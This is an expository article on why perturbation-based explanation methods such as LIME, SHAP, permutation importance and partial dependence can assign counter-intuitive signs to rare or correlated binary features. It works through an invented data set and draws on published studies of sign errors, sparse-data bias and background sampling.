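# Why perturbation-based explanations can give counter-intuitive results when training features are rare or correlated

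## What a perturbation-based explanation computes, and when its result is counter-intuitive

To produce a perturbation-based explanation of a machine-learning model's prediction, an analyst changes the model's inputs, or features, and records how the output changes. The features might be a patient's age and blood pressure, or the words in an email. If the predicted risk drops when the analyst changes only one feature, the analyst attributes part of the risk to that feature. The analyst can do this without looking inside the model, so the same procedure works for a neural network, a collection of decision trees or a plain regression.

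The output is usually one signed number per feature, called the feature's attribution. Its sign, or direction, shows whether the feature raises or lowers the prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates this with a model that predicts flu. Sneezing and headache counted towards the diagnosis, and the absence of fatigue counted against it. A doctor could compare these directions with medical knowledge before deciding whether to trust the model.

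An explanation sometimes gives a feature's effect a direction that looks wrong, showing that a feature lowers the risk when everyone in the field regards it as a risk factor. This can happen when a binary feature, which is either present (1) or absent (0), is rare in the training data or nearly always occurs together with another feature. The prevalence of a binary feature is the share of records in which it is present. Feature imbalance means that the feature is present in very few, or in nearly all, training records, whereas class imbalance concerns the outcome. A data set has balanced classes but an imbalanced feature if half the patients have the disease and only 4% take a particular drug.

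Many explanation methods work by removing features from a model. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 of them by three choices: how the method removes features, which behaviour of the model it analyses (one prediction, for example, or the error over a whole data set), and how it summarises the results for each feature. Most models need a value for every input, so the analyst has to supply some value for a removed feature. For a binary feature, this can only be the value already in the record or the opposite one. The methods differ in how often they use each value, and in which records.

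### An invented data set

A small invented data set illustrates the differences. It has 1,000 training records, two binary features called A and B, and a positive or negative outcome, where positive could mean a disease or a loan default.

| A | B | Training records | Positive | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 700 | 70 | 10% |
| 1 | 0 | 260 | 104 | 40% |
| 1 | 1 | 40 | 12 | 30% |
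| 0 | 1 | 0 | – | – |

Feature A has a prevalence of 30% and feature B has a prevalence of 4%. No training record has B without A. A combination of feature values that is missing from the training records, like this one, is called an empty cell. A model's prediction for an input unlike any it was trained on is called an extrapolation.

Suppose a model reproduces the shares in the table exactly. If f(A, B) is its prediction, then f(0, 0) = 0.10, f(1, 0) = 0.40 and f(1, 1) = 0.30. The model will also return a number for f(0, 1), but the training data do not determine what that number is.

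### How the main methods query the model

The simplest query changes one feature in one record. The toggle effect of a binary feature j is the prediction with the feature present minus the prediction with it absent, all other features kept fixed:

$$\Delta_j(x) = f(x_{j \leftarrow 1}) - f(x_{j \leftarrow 0})$$

Here x is the record, and the arrow marks the value assigned to feature j. For a record with A=1 and B=1, the toggle effect of B is 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10, or minus 10 percentage points. Occlusion is a similar measure. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines it as the prediction for the original record minus the prediction after a reference value replaces the feature. If the reference value is zero, occlusion equals the toggle effect for any record that has the feature. For a record that lacks the feature, occlusion is zero because the replacement changes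 nothing, while the toggle effect still compares the predictions with and without the feature.

Permutation importance works on a whole data set at once. The analyst shuffles one feature's values among the records, runs the model again and measures how much its error rises. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the formula, which goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman's work on random forests in 2001:

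$$VI_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ L\big(y_i, f(x_i^{\pi,j})\big) - L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big) \right]$$

L is the loss, a measure of how far the prediction lies from the true outcome y, and the superscript marks the record after shuffling. Shuffling replaces the feature's value with that of another, randomly chosen record. If the analyst shuffles B in the invented data, its 40 ones scatter over all 1,000 records, and on average 28 of them land in records without A. The score measures how much the model's accuracy depends on B. It has no direction in the sense used here, because it can be large whether B raises the prediction, lowers it, or does each in different records.

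A partial dependence plot restores the direction. The analyst writes the same value b into feature j of every record and averages the predictions:

$$PD_j(b) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_{i,\,j \leftarrow b})$$

For a binary feature, the partial dependence plot has two points, and the difference PD(1) − PD(0) is the average toggle effect over all records. In the invented data, setting B to 0 for every record gives an average of 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.19. Setting B to 1 gives 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.7 × f(0, 1), so the prediction for the empty cell, f(0, 1), gets 70% of the weight. A variant, the individual conditional expectation plot, draws a separate line for each record instead of averaging. For a binary feature, the change along each line is that record's toggle effect.

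LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced with the flu example, replaces the model by a simpler one in the neighbourhood of a single record. It proceeds in steps. The software creates many random variants of the record and runs the model on each. It gives every variant a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original. Then it fits a linear model to the predictions, and the coefficients of that linear model are the attributions. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

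$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big[f(z) - g(z')\big]^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where z is a variant, z′ is the same variant written as a string of ones and zeros for "kept" and "removed", π is the proximity weight and Ω is a penalty that keeps g short enough to read.

The replacement values depend on the kind of data. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues created variants only by removing randomly chosen words from the document. For tables, according to its documentation, the LIME software draws categorical features at their frequency in the training data and records whether each draw matches the original value. Covert and colleagues note that a removed categorical feature therefore always receives a different value from its original one, which for a binary feature is the opposite value. The software creates 5,000 variants by default and fits them with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that shrinks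 large coefficients.

In the invented data, about 200 of the 5,000 variants would have B present, because B's prevalence is 4%. The package draws the features independently, so about 140 of those 200 would lack A. The linear fit allows only one coefficient for B, which has to combine the 10-point drop among variants with A and whatever the model predicts for the 140 variants in the empty cell. However, the proximity weights reduce the influence of variants that differ from the record in both features.

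Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in the early 1950s as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. Applied to a model, the players are the features and the winnings are the prediction. The analyst adds the features one at a time and notes how the prediction moves as each arrives. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which features can be added:

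$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

N is the set of all d features, S is a set of features already added, and v(S) is the prediction when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the probability that the features before j in a random order are exactly those in S.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based the widely used SHAP method on this formula. They proved that, once v is fixed, only one way of splitting a prediction into a sum of feature effects has three properties they considered desirable: the effects add up to the prediction, a feature missing from the input has no effect, and a feature's attribution never falls when a change to the model increases that feature's contribution or leaves it the same. The theorem does not specify v, which depends on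 the choice of replacement values.

SHAP usually fills in the missing features with values from a set of records called background data, then averages the predictions. Marginal replacement draws these values without regard to the kept features, while conditional replacement draws values that occur together with the kept features. Sarpong and Commey note that the two generally agree only when the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional replacement, then assumed independence to make it computable. The software uses marginal replacement by default.

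We return to the record with A=1 and B=1, using the training records as background data. Before any feature is known, v is the average prediction, 0.186. Adding A first brings it to 0.96 × 0.40 + 0.04 × 0.30 = 0.396, since 96% of the values that marginal replacement draws for B are zeros. Adding B then brings it to 0.30, a contribution of −0.096. This is slightly smaller than the full toggle effect because 4% of the draws leave B at 1. In the other order, B is added first and 70% of the replacement values for A are zeros, so the calculation needs f(0, 1). The Shapley value of B is the average of the two contributions, and only the first relies entirely on feature combinations that occur in the training data.

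### Why analysts use held-out records

Analysts often compute explanations on held-out data, which are records not used to train the model. SLDS-LMU's *PFI*, a chapter in a machine-learning course book from LMU Munich, gives a statistical reason for doing this with permutation importance. The score is a difference between two errors, and a model's error on its training records underestimates its error on new ones. scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, a page in the guide to a popular Python library, adds that scores on held-out data show which features help the model generalise, and that a feature important only on the training data may cause overfitting, where the model fits accidents of the sample.

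Another, practical reason is that people want explanations for new patients or applicants, who are not in the training data.

Using held-out data has limited benefit because, of these methods, only permutation importance uses the true outcome y. Toggle effects, partial dependence, LIME and Shapley values depend only on the model and the feature values. A held-out record with A=1 and B=1 therefore has exactly the same toggle effect as a training record with A=1 and B=1, even if the model has learned B's effect badly. Even for permutation importance, rarity limits what the outcomes can show, because a held-out set of 250 records would contain about ten with B.

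### The puzzle

In the training data, 12 of the 40 records with B are positive (30%), compared with 174 of the 960 records without B (18.1%), so an analyst who ignores A might naturally call B a warning sign.

The same analyst explains the prediction for a held-out record with A=1 and B=1. The model predicts 30% for this record and 40% when the analyst switches B off and leaves A unchanged. The toggle effect is −10 percentage points, so the explanation gives B a negative direction, as though B lowered the risk.

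A result is counter-intuitive when the arithmetic is correct but the result conflicts with what a reasonable person who knows the data or the field would expect. The conflict might come from the model, from the reader's expectation, or from the way the explanation queries the model, and each calls for a different remedy. For example, a clearer chart may help a reader who has misread a correct number, but retraining the model will not.

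### Where such a result can come from

**The model learned a wrong effect from few records.** It learned about B from 40 records, 12 of them positive. If four more of those records had been positive, the share would have been 40% and the toggle effect zero. With five more, the effect would have been positive. An explanation computed from such a model can describe the model accurately and still mislead anyone who takes it as a description of the world.

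Good test accuracy does not rule out this kind of error. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Held-out accuracy presumably stayed high because the held-out posts came from the same collection and shared this false pattern. "Posting" was common, so the example does not show the effect of small samples, but an error involving a rare feature is even easier to miss, since an error in 4% of the records barely changes the overall accuracy.

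**The model is right, but the reader expected a different quantity.** Comparing 30% with 18.1% shows how risk differs between records with and without B. That difference partly reflects A, which is associated with high risk, because all the records with B also have A, while only 260 of the 960 records without B do. Comparing 30% with 40% gives the toggle effect, which holds A fixed.

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two types of association between a feature and the outcome. An unconditional association ignores all other features, while a conditional association is what the feature adds when other features are already known. In the paper's example, a doctor with several biomarkers may want to know which are associated with the disease at all, or whether measuring one more is worthwhile when the others are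 known. Neither type of association implies the other. For example, if two features are independent fair coin flips and the outcome is positive when exactly one shows heads, neither coin alone helps predict the outcome, but together they predict it perfectly. Ewald and colleagues conclude that no single importance score can provide insight into more than one type of association at a time.

The gap is especially hard to see with suppressor variables, which are features unrelated to the outcome by themselves that improve prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. For example, suppose a forehead thermometer reads too high in warm rooms. Room temperature has nothing to do with fever, but a good model will correct the reading for it, so a faithful explanation will show a warm room lowering the predicted chance of fever. A doctor who sees only this negative effect may well suspect a bug.

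The result also depends on which record the prediction is compared with. Sarpong and Commey take a model that multiplies two binary features, and explain its prediction for a record that has both. Each feature gets half the credit if the comparison is a record with neither, but the second gets all of it if the comparison is a record that already has the first. Both answers are correct. Readers may also want to know something that none of these calculations measures, such as what would happen to a patient if a doctor removed B. The toggle effect comes from changing B in the model's input, not in the patient. Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2021) observed in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance to the Data* that scientists used both tools to learn about real relationships, although no theory connected the tools to the process that generated the data.

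The explanation relies on inputs that the training data never contained. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model whose inputs include both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women, and the explanation averages the model's outputs for these men with the rest.

Ewald and colleagues construct a case in which such inputs produce the entire result. Two features are always equal, both are unrelated to the outcome, and the model predicts the first minus the second. The prediction is therefore always zero on real records, and the average squared error is 1 when the outcome has variance 1. Shuffling the first feature breaks the equality and raises the error to 3, so the feature gets an importance of 2 even though it is unrelated to the outcome and never affects the prediction for a record that could occur.

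Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, examined the quality of the predictions themselves. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the cases to which it gives a 30% probability turn out positive. They found that neural classifiers for tables and images were often badly calibrated on the altered inputs that explanation methods generate. They also proved that, for a standard loss function, the calibration error subtracts directly from the measured predictive power of a set of features. Their theorem concerns how much features appear to matter across a data set. It does not show that the direction of a feature's apparent effect reverses, or address rare binary features specifically.

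In the invented data, the drop of 10 points does not depend on extrapolation. Switching B off in a record with A=1 and B=1 gives A=1 and B=0, a combination found in 260 training records. Switching A off in the same record gives A=0 and B=1, which is the empty cell. Most of the queries with B present in a partial dependence plot also fall in that cell, as do some of the queries used to compute the LIME coefficient and the Shapley value. Two explanations of one prediction can therefore differ in how much they depend on extrapolation, even when both give B a negative sign.

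## Calculations for a rare feature: errors in the learned effect and the arithmetic of its attribution

The 10-point drop needs no extrapolation, but it comes from only 40 records with B, which may be too few to get even the sign right. When a model learns the effect perfectly, the attribution still depends on how common the feature is.

### How uncertain the learned effect is

The standard error of an estimate is roughly its typical distance from the true value over repeated samples. For the difference between the 30% share of positives among the 40 records with B and the 40% share among the 260 with A alone, it is

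$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{40} + \frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{260}} \approx 0.079$$

or about 7.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval reaches about two standard errors either way, so it runs from about −25 to +5 points. The data are compatible with a large protective effect, with no effect and with a small harmful one.

Most of this uncertainty comes from the 40 records with B. Even with unlimited further records that have A but not B, the standard error would only fall to 7.2 points. The analyst would need about 125 records with B, at the same shares, for the interval to exclude zero. The toggle effect is −10 points every time, so it doesn't show this uncertainty.

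Now suppose that B really raises the rate from a known 40% to 50%. The number of positive records with B follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of fair coin flips, so we can calculate how often the sample makes B appear to lower the rate.

| Records with B | Positives that give a share below 40% | Chance of this |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 or fewer | 36% |
| 40 | 15 or fewer | 7.7% |
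| 400 | 159 or fewer | under 0.01% |

In a data set with 50 such features, each with 40 records and a true effect of +10 points, about four would show the wrong sign, because each has a 7.7% chance of doing so.

In the invented data, however, only 12 of the 40 records are positive, which is 30% rather than just below 40%. If the true rate were 50%, fewer than 1% of samples of 40 records would have 12 or fewer positives. If B made no difference and the true rate were 40%, about 13% would. Chance could therefore easily have produced the negative sign if B had no effect, but probably not if B added 10 points.

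### Sign errors with and without a significance test

Statisticians call a wrong direction a Type S (sign) error. *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (2009) traces this term, and Type M error for a wrong magnitude, to Gelman and Tuerlinckx (2000). The usual definition counts only statistically significant results. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), for example, Type S error is the probability that a significant observed difference has the wrong sign.

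How often this happens depends on a study's power, its chance of finding a significant result when there is a real effect. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) repeats a calculation by Gelman and Carlin (2014) for a study with 6% power. In such a study, 24% of significant results would have the wrong sign, and significant results would exaggerate the effect by a factor of 9.7 on average. *Refiltering hypothesis tests to control sign error* (2016) puts the share of wrong signs at about 20% when power also rounds to 6%, and finds it negligible once power exceeds about 30%.

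If B's true effect were +2 points, its standard error of 7.9 points would give a power of just under 6%, about the same as in Gelman and Carlin's study. But an explanation method gives every feature a sign without testing for significance, so the chance of a wrong sign would be about 40%, rather than the 24% that applies to significant results. Published Type S rates therefore understate the risk for someone reading a list of attributions.

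Looking only at the largest attributions does not solve the problem. As *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* points out, large estimates are large partly because their standard errors are large. If a model has many rare features, those with the largest estimated effects are likely to include a disproportionate number of overestimates.

### Perfect separation and sparse-data bias

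So far the model has reproduced the shares in the table. Some real models treat a rare feature differently, and logistic regression can make the error much worse. It uses odds, the number of positive records divided by the number of negative ones. Among the invented records with A, the odds are 12/28 with B and 104/156 without it. The odds ratio is therefore 0.64, where 1 would mean no difference.

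If every record with a feature has the same outcome, which statisticians call perfect separation, no finite coefficient fits best because a larger one always fits slightly better. The software then either reports a failure or stops at a very large coefficient, whose sign depends on the outcome those records happened to share. This happens more often with rare features. At a true rate of 50%, three records all have the same outcome in 25% of samples, but eight records do so in only 0.8%.

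Estimates can also be far too large when there is no perfect separation. *Bias in Odds Ratios From Logistic Regression Methods With Sparse Data Sets* (Gosho, Ohigashi and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this problem, called sparse-data bias, with a study of 2,992 births. Ten of the pregnancies involved hydramnios, an excess of amniotic fluid, and these accounted for one of the 17 deaths. The odds ratio for hydramnios was about 21, and it rose to 60 after the original analysts adjusted for other risk factors. If that one infant had survived, there would have been perfect separation and the estimated effect would have reversed, with the model treating hydramnios as complete protection against death.

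Gosho and colleagues also ran simulations in which 5%, 10% or 20% of participants had the feature. With 100 participants, a prevalence of 5%, five expected positive outcomes and a true odds ratio of 1, ordinary logistic regression gave an average odds ratio of 3.91. Firth's method, a correction that always gives a finite answer, averaged 4.90. These averages probably overstate the problem, because the main comparison included only data sets for which ordinary logistic regression gave an estimate, and so dropped samples in which no one with the feature had a positive outcome. Gosho and colleagues note that the odds ratios were generally lower without this restriction.

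The hydramnios data do not have that limitation, but a finite estimate was not necessarily plausible there either. With eight risk factors in the model, ordinary logistic regression gave an odds ratio of 50.9 and Firth's method gave 61.8. Two Bayesian methods, which start from the assumption that very large effects are unlikely, gave 5.5 and 7.8. The true value is unknown, and in the simulations the method that gave 5.5 also shrank real effects too much, averaging 1.70 where the true odds ratio was 4.

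### What regularisation does to a rare feature

Most machine-learning models use some form of regularisation, a penalty on complexity that discourages large coefficients. A feature keeps a large coefficient only if the improvement in fit outweighs the penalty, and a rare feature can improve the fit in only a few records.

Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, worked out the consequences for ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients, and for the lasso, which penalises their absolute size and can set them to zero. In the simplest case, with uncorrelated features, no noise and no rescaling, their formulas become

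$$\hat b_{\text{ridge}} = b\,\frac{n p(1-p)}{n p(1-p) + \lambda}, \qquad |\hat b_{\text{lasso}}| = \max\left(|b| - \frac{\lambda}{n p(1-p)},\; 0\right)$$

Here b is the true effect, p the prevalence, n the number of records and λ the strength of the penalty. With 1,000 records, np(1−p) is 250 for a feature present in half of them and 38.4 for one present in 4%, like B. A ridge penalty of 50 leaves 83% of the common feature's effect but only 43% of the rare feature's. If both features have an effect of 10 points, a lasso penalty of 4 leaves 8.4 points for the common feature and reduces the rare feature's effect to zero. A prevalence of 96% gives the same results as 4%, because p(1−p) is the same.

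Larsson and Wallin tested the lasso on simulated data with 500 records and 1,000 binary features, 20 of which had a true coefficient of 1. Without rescaling, the lasso consistently gave a coefficient of zero to the one of these 20 features that was present in 99% of the records.

An analyst can avoid this bias by rescaling the features before fitting the model. Dividing each binary feature by its standard deviation removes p from the ridge formula, and dividing by its variance removes p from the lasso formula. But rescaling also makes the estimates more variable, so an effect that the lasso would otherwise have set to zero can come out positive or negative.

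Regularisation does not correct a wrong sign. When features are uncorrelated, ridge regression multiplies the estimate by a positive fraction, so a wrong sign stays wrong and only the size shrinks. (With correlated features, a penalty can also move part of one feature's effect to another and so change a sign.)

*Penalized logistic regression with low prevalence exposures beyond high dimensional settings* (Doerken, Avalos and colleagues, 2019) examines far rarer features than B. The data covered 50,728 French drivers involved in road accidents and 234 prescription medicines, half of which had a prevalence below 0.1%. Ordinary logistic regression gave 21 medicines an odds ratio above 7.4 or below 0.14, values that Doerken and colleagues considered implausible.

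They then simulated 100 smaller data sets of 10,000 records each, in which only five of 50 features affected the outcome. The table shows how often each method selected these five features. Boosting here means building a regression model in many small steps.

| Prevalence | Records expected in 10,000 | Logistic regression | Firth | Ridge | Lasso | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 0.5 | 5% | 0% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
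| 0.02% | 2 | 29% | 0% | 4% | 32% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 54% | 36% | 37% | 52% | 60% |
| 0.6% | 60 | 100% | 99% | 97% | 86% | 100% |
| 3% | 300 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The lasso selected the rarest feature 17% of the time, but it also selected 24% of the irrelevant features of similar rarity, so the 17% does not show that it detected a real effect. With about ten records, every method failed in at least 40% of the data sets to detect a real effect that multiplied or divided the odds by 2.7. An explanation of such a model would often give the feature no effect, which a reader could easily mistake for evidence that the feature is harmless.

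### Minimum leaf sizes in decision trees

A decision tree divides the records into groups, called leaves, and in the simplest case predicts the average outcome in each leaf. Analysts can set a minimum leaf size to stop the tree from fitting very small groups. This setting can determine whether the model uses a rare binary feature.

If the minimum leaf size is above 40 records, no tree trained on the invented data can split on B, because the group with B would be too small. The model would pool all 300 records with A and predict 116/300, or 38.7%, for each, so the toggle effect of B would be zero. With a minimum of five, the tree can split on B and then divide those 40 records by any other features in the data. The effect in one leaf might then come from eight records, and with that few, a true increase of 10 points has a 36% chance of looking like a decrease.

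In *Beyond Binary Cutoffs*, Cha, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained boosted decision trees on 1,000 emergency patients with suspected urinary stones, requiring at least 30 patients per leaf to avoid fitting sparse subgroups. One of their main findings was that high levels of C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, lowered the predicted chance of a stone. Only 21 patients had a level above 3 mg/dL, too few for a leaf of their own, so their attributions partly reflect patients with lower levels.

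### The attribution of a feature in an additive model

Suppose now that the model has learned every effect correctly and simply adds them up:

$$f(x) = a + \sum_k b_k x_k$$

The constant a is the prediction for a record with none of the features, and b is each feature's effect. Shapley values with marginal replacement take only a few steps to work out. Before the method adds feature j, it fills in j from the background data, where the average value is the prevalence p. On average, feature j therefore contributes b times p to the prediction. Once the method adds the feature, it contributes b times its actual value x. Everything else stays the same, so the change is b(x−p) whichever features came before. The average over all orders is then

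$$\phi_j = b_j\,(x_j - p_j)$$

The invented data fit this formula if we assume the model predicts zero for the empty cell. The model is then f = 0.10 + 0.30A − 0.10B. For the record with A=1 and B=1, the attributions are 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 for A and −0.10 × 0.96 = −0.096 for B. These attributions and the average prediction of 0.186 add up to the model's prediction of 0.30.

A record without B gets −0.10 × (0 − 0.04), or +0.004. B's attribution is therefore positive in 960 of the 1,000 records, even though B lowers the prediction. The positive sign is correct because lacking a feature that lowers risk slightly raises a record's prediction relative to the average. A reader who takes the sign as the effect of having B will wrongly conclude that B raises the prediction. Lundberg and Lee's rule that a missing feature has no effect does not apply here, because it concerns features that the explanation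 leaves out, not features whose value is zero.

The table shows the results for a feature that raises the prediction by 10 points, at three different prevalences.

| | p = 0.5 | p = 0.04 | p = 0.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution when present | +5.0 points | +9.6 points | +0.4 points |
| Attribution when absent | −5.0 points | −0.4 points | −9.6 points |
| Mean absolute attribution | 5.0 points | 0.77 points | 0.77 points |

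A rare feature's attribution is almost its whole effect when the feature is present and almost zero when it is absent. The reverse is true of a feature that nearly every record has. A serious risk factor present in 96% of patients would get an attribution of less than half a point for almost all of them, because having it barely distinguishes them from the average.

When B is present, the formula also passes 96% of any error in the learned effect, b, on to B's attribution, which therefore has a standard error of about 7.5 points. For a feature present in half of the 1,000 records, with outcome rates near 40%, the standard error of the effect would be about 3.1 points, and the formula would halve this to about 1.5. A rare feature's effect is therefore less certain, and when the feature is present, its attribution includes a larger share of that uncertainty.

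The formula requires an additive model. To explain their model, Cha and colleagues replaced one feature at a time with background values and kept the others fixed, which gives b(x−p) exactly in an additive model. Boosted trees can include interactions, where one feature's effect depends on another, and then the contributions need not add up to the prediction. In their study, the average gap between the two was 0.069, larger than the most influential feature's mean absolute contribution of 0.044.

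### Why rare features rank low in averages

Analysts often rank features by their mean absolute attribution over all records. A share p of the records has an attribution of size |b|(1−p), and a share 1−p has one of size |b|p, so the average is

$$p\,|b|(1-p) + (1-p)\,|b|\,p = 2\,|b|\,p(1-p)$$

This is 0.5|b| for a feature present in half the records and 0.077|b| for one present in 4%. The rare feature would need an effect of 65 points to match a common feature with an effect of 10.

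Permutation importance also depends on p(1−p). Shuffling changes an additive model's prediction by b(x′−x), where x′ is the value from the other record. This difference is zero if both records have the same value, and 1 or −1 otherwise, which happens with probability 2p(1−p). If the model's errors average out to zero both with and without the feature, the expected rise in squared error per record is

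$$2\,b^2\,p(1-p)$$

For an effect of 10 points, this is 0.005 at a prevalence of 50% and 0.00077 at 4%. Because the effect is squared, the rare feature would need an effect of about 25 points to match the common one. Squaring also exaggerates the difference between strong and weak effects. In the additive version of the invented data, A's effect is three times as large as B's, but its permutation importance is 49 times as large.

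A feature can therefore rank low and still have a large effect on a few people. B's mean absolute attribution is 0.77 points over all 1,000 records and 9.6 points over the 40 that have B. An analyst who removes the features at the bottom of the list, or checks only the signs of those at the top, will probably never look at B.

### Should the rarer value get more credit?

The formula can give different attributions to features with identical effects. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, illustrate this with a model that adds two independent features, each of which can be 1 or 2. The first is 2 with probability p and the second with probability q. When both are 2, their attributions are 1−p and 1−q. They call this a failure of symmetry because the model treats the two features identically, and they warn that a reader may conclude that it treats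 them differently.

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum reply to an earlier version of the paper. They argue that the attributions are meant to explain why a prediction differs from the average, and that a value further from its average contributes more to that difference. A feature whose value equals its average contributes nothing. They add that the symmetry rule for Shapley values still holds, because it applies to the function v, and v is not symmetric here. Knowing only the first feature gives a different expected prediction from knowing only the second.

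Both sides agree on the arithmetic but disagree about what readers want to know. Suppose a patient has two risk factors that each add 10 points, one with a prevalence of 4% and the other with a prevalence of 50%. Their attributions are 9.6 and 5 points. Janzing and colleagues are right that the rare factor does more to explain why this patient differs from the average patient. But switching off either factor in the model would lower the prediction by 10 points. A doctor who uses the attributions to choose which factor to investigate first would see a difference that is unrelated to the size of the effects.

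Sundararajan and Najmi prefer to compare the record with a single reference record, or baseline. If the baseline has neither risk factor, both factors get 10 points whatever their prevalence, and absence always gets zero. Records without B then no longer show a positive value for B that could be misread. If the baseline is the average of each feature, the additive model gives b(x−p) again. The analyst therefore has to choose the baseline deliberately and tell the reader what it is.

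### Small background samples

The p in the formula is the prevalence in the background data, which may differ from the prevalence in the training data. Computing time grows with the number of background rows, so analysts often use a small sample. According to Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, the official SHAP documentation suggests 100 randomly chosen rows. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, also say that the official tutorials widely use 100 rows. Applied studies still follow this practice. For example, Cha and colleagues drew 100 of their 1,000 patients at random in their urinary stone study.

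If a feature has a prevalence of 0.5%, the chance that 100 random background rows contain no case is 0.995 to the power of 100, or 61%. The formula then uses a prevalence of zero. Records with the feature are hardly affected, since their attribution is b instead of 0.995b, but records without it get zero instead of −0.005b. In the other 39% of samples, the background prevalence is at least 1%, twice the true figure, so the attribution for lacking the feature is at least double what it should be.

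These errors are small on the probability scale. Each of the 100 rows has a weight of 1%, so replacing one row can change the average prediction by at most one percentage point. The change has no such limit in log-odds, the scale on which logistic regression adds up its effects, because perfect separation can make a coefficient extremely large.

Rankings are more sensitive. The feature's mean absolute attribution falls to about half its correct value with no background cases and rises to about one and a half times the correct value with one.

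Cha and colleagues repeated their analysis with 50 and 200 background rows and found essentially the same overall ranking. This is reassuring for common features, but a ranking averaged over all patients would hardly reveal a problem with a rare one. Even with 200 rows, 37% of background samples would contain no case of a feature with a prevalence of 0.5%.

Larger background samples help. Yuan and colleagues explained a neural network that predicted deaths in intensive care, drawing 100 background samples at each size. When they increased the size from 100 to 1,000 rows, the variance of the Shapley values for age, summed over patients, fell from 153 to 11. They recommend using as many rows as the computing budget allows. All 21 features in their table were continuous measurements such as heart rate, so the study did not directly test rare binary features. For a feature with a prevalence of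 0.5%, increasing the sample from 100 to 1,000 rows would reduce the chance of drawing no case from 61% to 0.7%.

To measure how much explanations changed between runs, Hwang and colleagues explained each prediction five times, using a different background sample of 100 rows each time and keeping the model fixed. For a neural network trained on credit data, the top-ranked feature differed in 43% of the comparisons between two runs. The background sample may not be the only cause, because the software also sampled combinations of features at random, which the researchers could not fully control.

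They also tested k-means, which groups similar records and uses one representative of each group as background. This made the explanations much more stable, but on the credit data they were three to eight times further from those computed with the full training data than explanations from random samples were. K-means can also mislead for a rare binary feature such as B, because the software rounds each representative's values to ones that occur in the data. A group in which 4% of the records have B therefore gets a representative without B. If B's records are spread thinly over many groups, the background prevalence will be zero in every run, and B's attribution will be a perfectly stable zero for every record without B.

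## Calculations for correlated features: how a sign can reverse

A rare feature can get the wrong sign because the model learned its effect from too few records. Correlation causes a different problem, which unlimited data would not solve. When two features tend to occur together, there is more than one correct way to measure the effect of either, and the results can have opposite signs.

### Why B's association and toggle effect disagree

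In the invented data, B's association with the outcome is +11.9 percentage points (30% against 18.1%), while its toggle effect is −10 points.

The difference comes from A, which is 72.9 points more common among records with B (100% against 27.1%). Having A without B raises the share of positive records by 30 points. The association includes this effect of A, and the toggle effect leaves it out:

$$\underbrace{11.9}_{\text{association of B}} = \underbrace{-10}_{\text{toggle effect of B}} + \underbrace{30 \times 0.729}_{\text{contribution of A}}$$

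B's association and its toggle effect have opposite signs if 8 to 15 of its 40 records are positive. The association is positive if at least 8 are, and the toggle effect is negative if at most 15 are.

The association has a standard error of about 7.4 points, and the toggle effect has one of about 7.9. The 21.9-point gap between the two estimates is much more certain, with a standard error of about 2.4, because both use the same 40 records and their shared random error cancels in the subtraction. More data would make each estimate more precise but would not remove the gap.

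This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which an association disappears or reverses once the analyst holds a third variable fixed. *Simpson’s Paradox is suppression, but Lord’s Paradox is neither* (Nickerson and Brown, 2019) gives a well-known example of two treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive method in 83%. But open surgery did better for both large stones (73% against 69%) and small ones (93% against 87%). It looked worse overall because 263 of the 350 open operations were for large stones, which are harder to treat, compared with 80 of the 350 less invasive procedures. In the invented data, the reversal can appear only among records with A, since no record has B without A.

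Nickerson and Brown also give the condition for a reversal in a linear regression on two features. If all three correlations are positive, the sign of B reverses when

$$r_{AB} > \frac{r_{YB}}{r_{YA}}$$

where r is the correlation between the two variables in the subscript and Y is the outcome. In the invented data, A and B have a correlation of 0.31. Their correlations with the outcome are 0.34 and 0.06, which gives a ratio of 0.18, so the sign reverses. The weaker a feature's own association with the outcome, the less correlation with another feature it takes to reverse its sign. Rare features are especially vulnerable because their correlations with the outcome are usually small.

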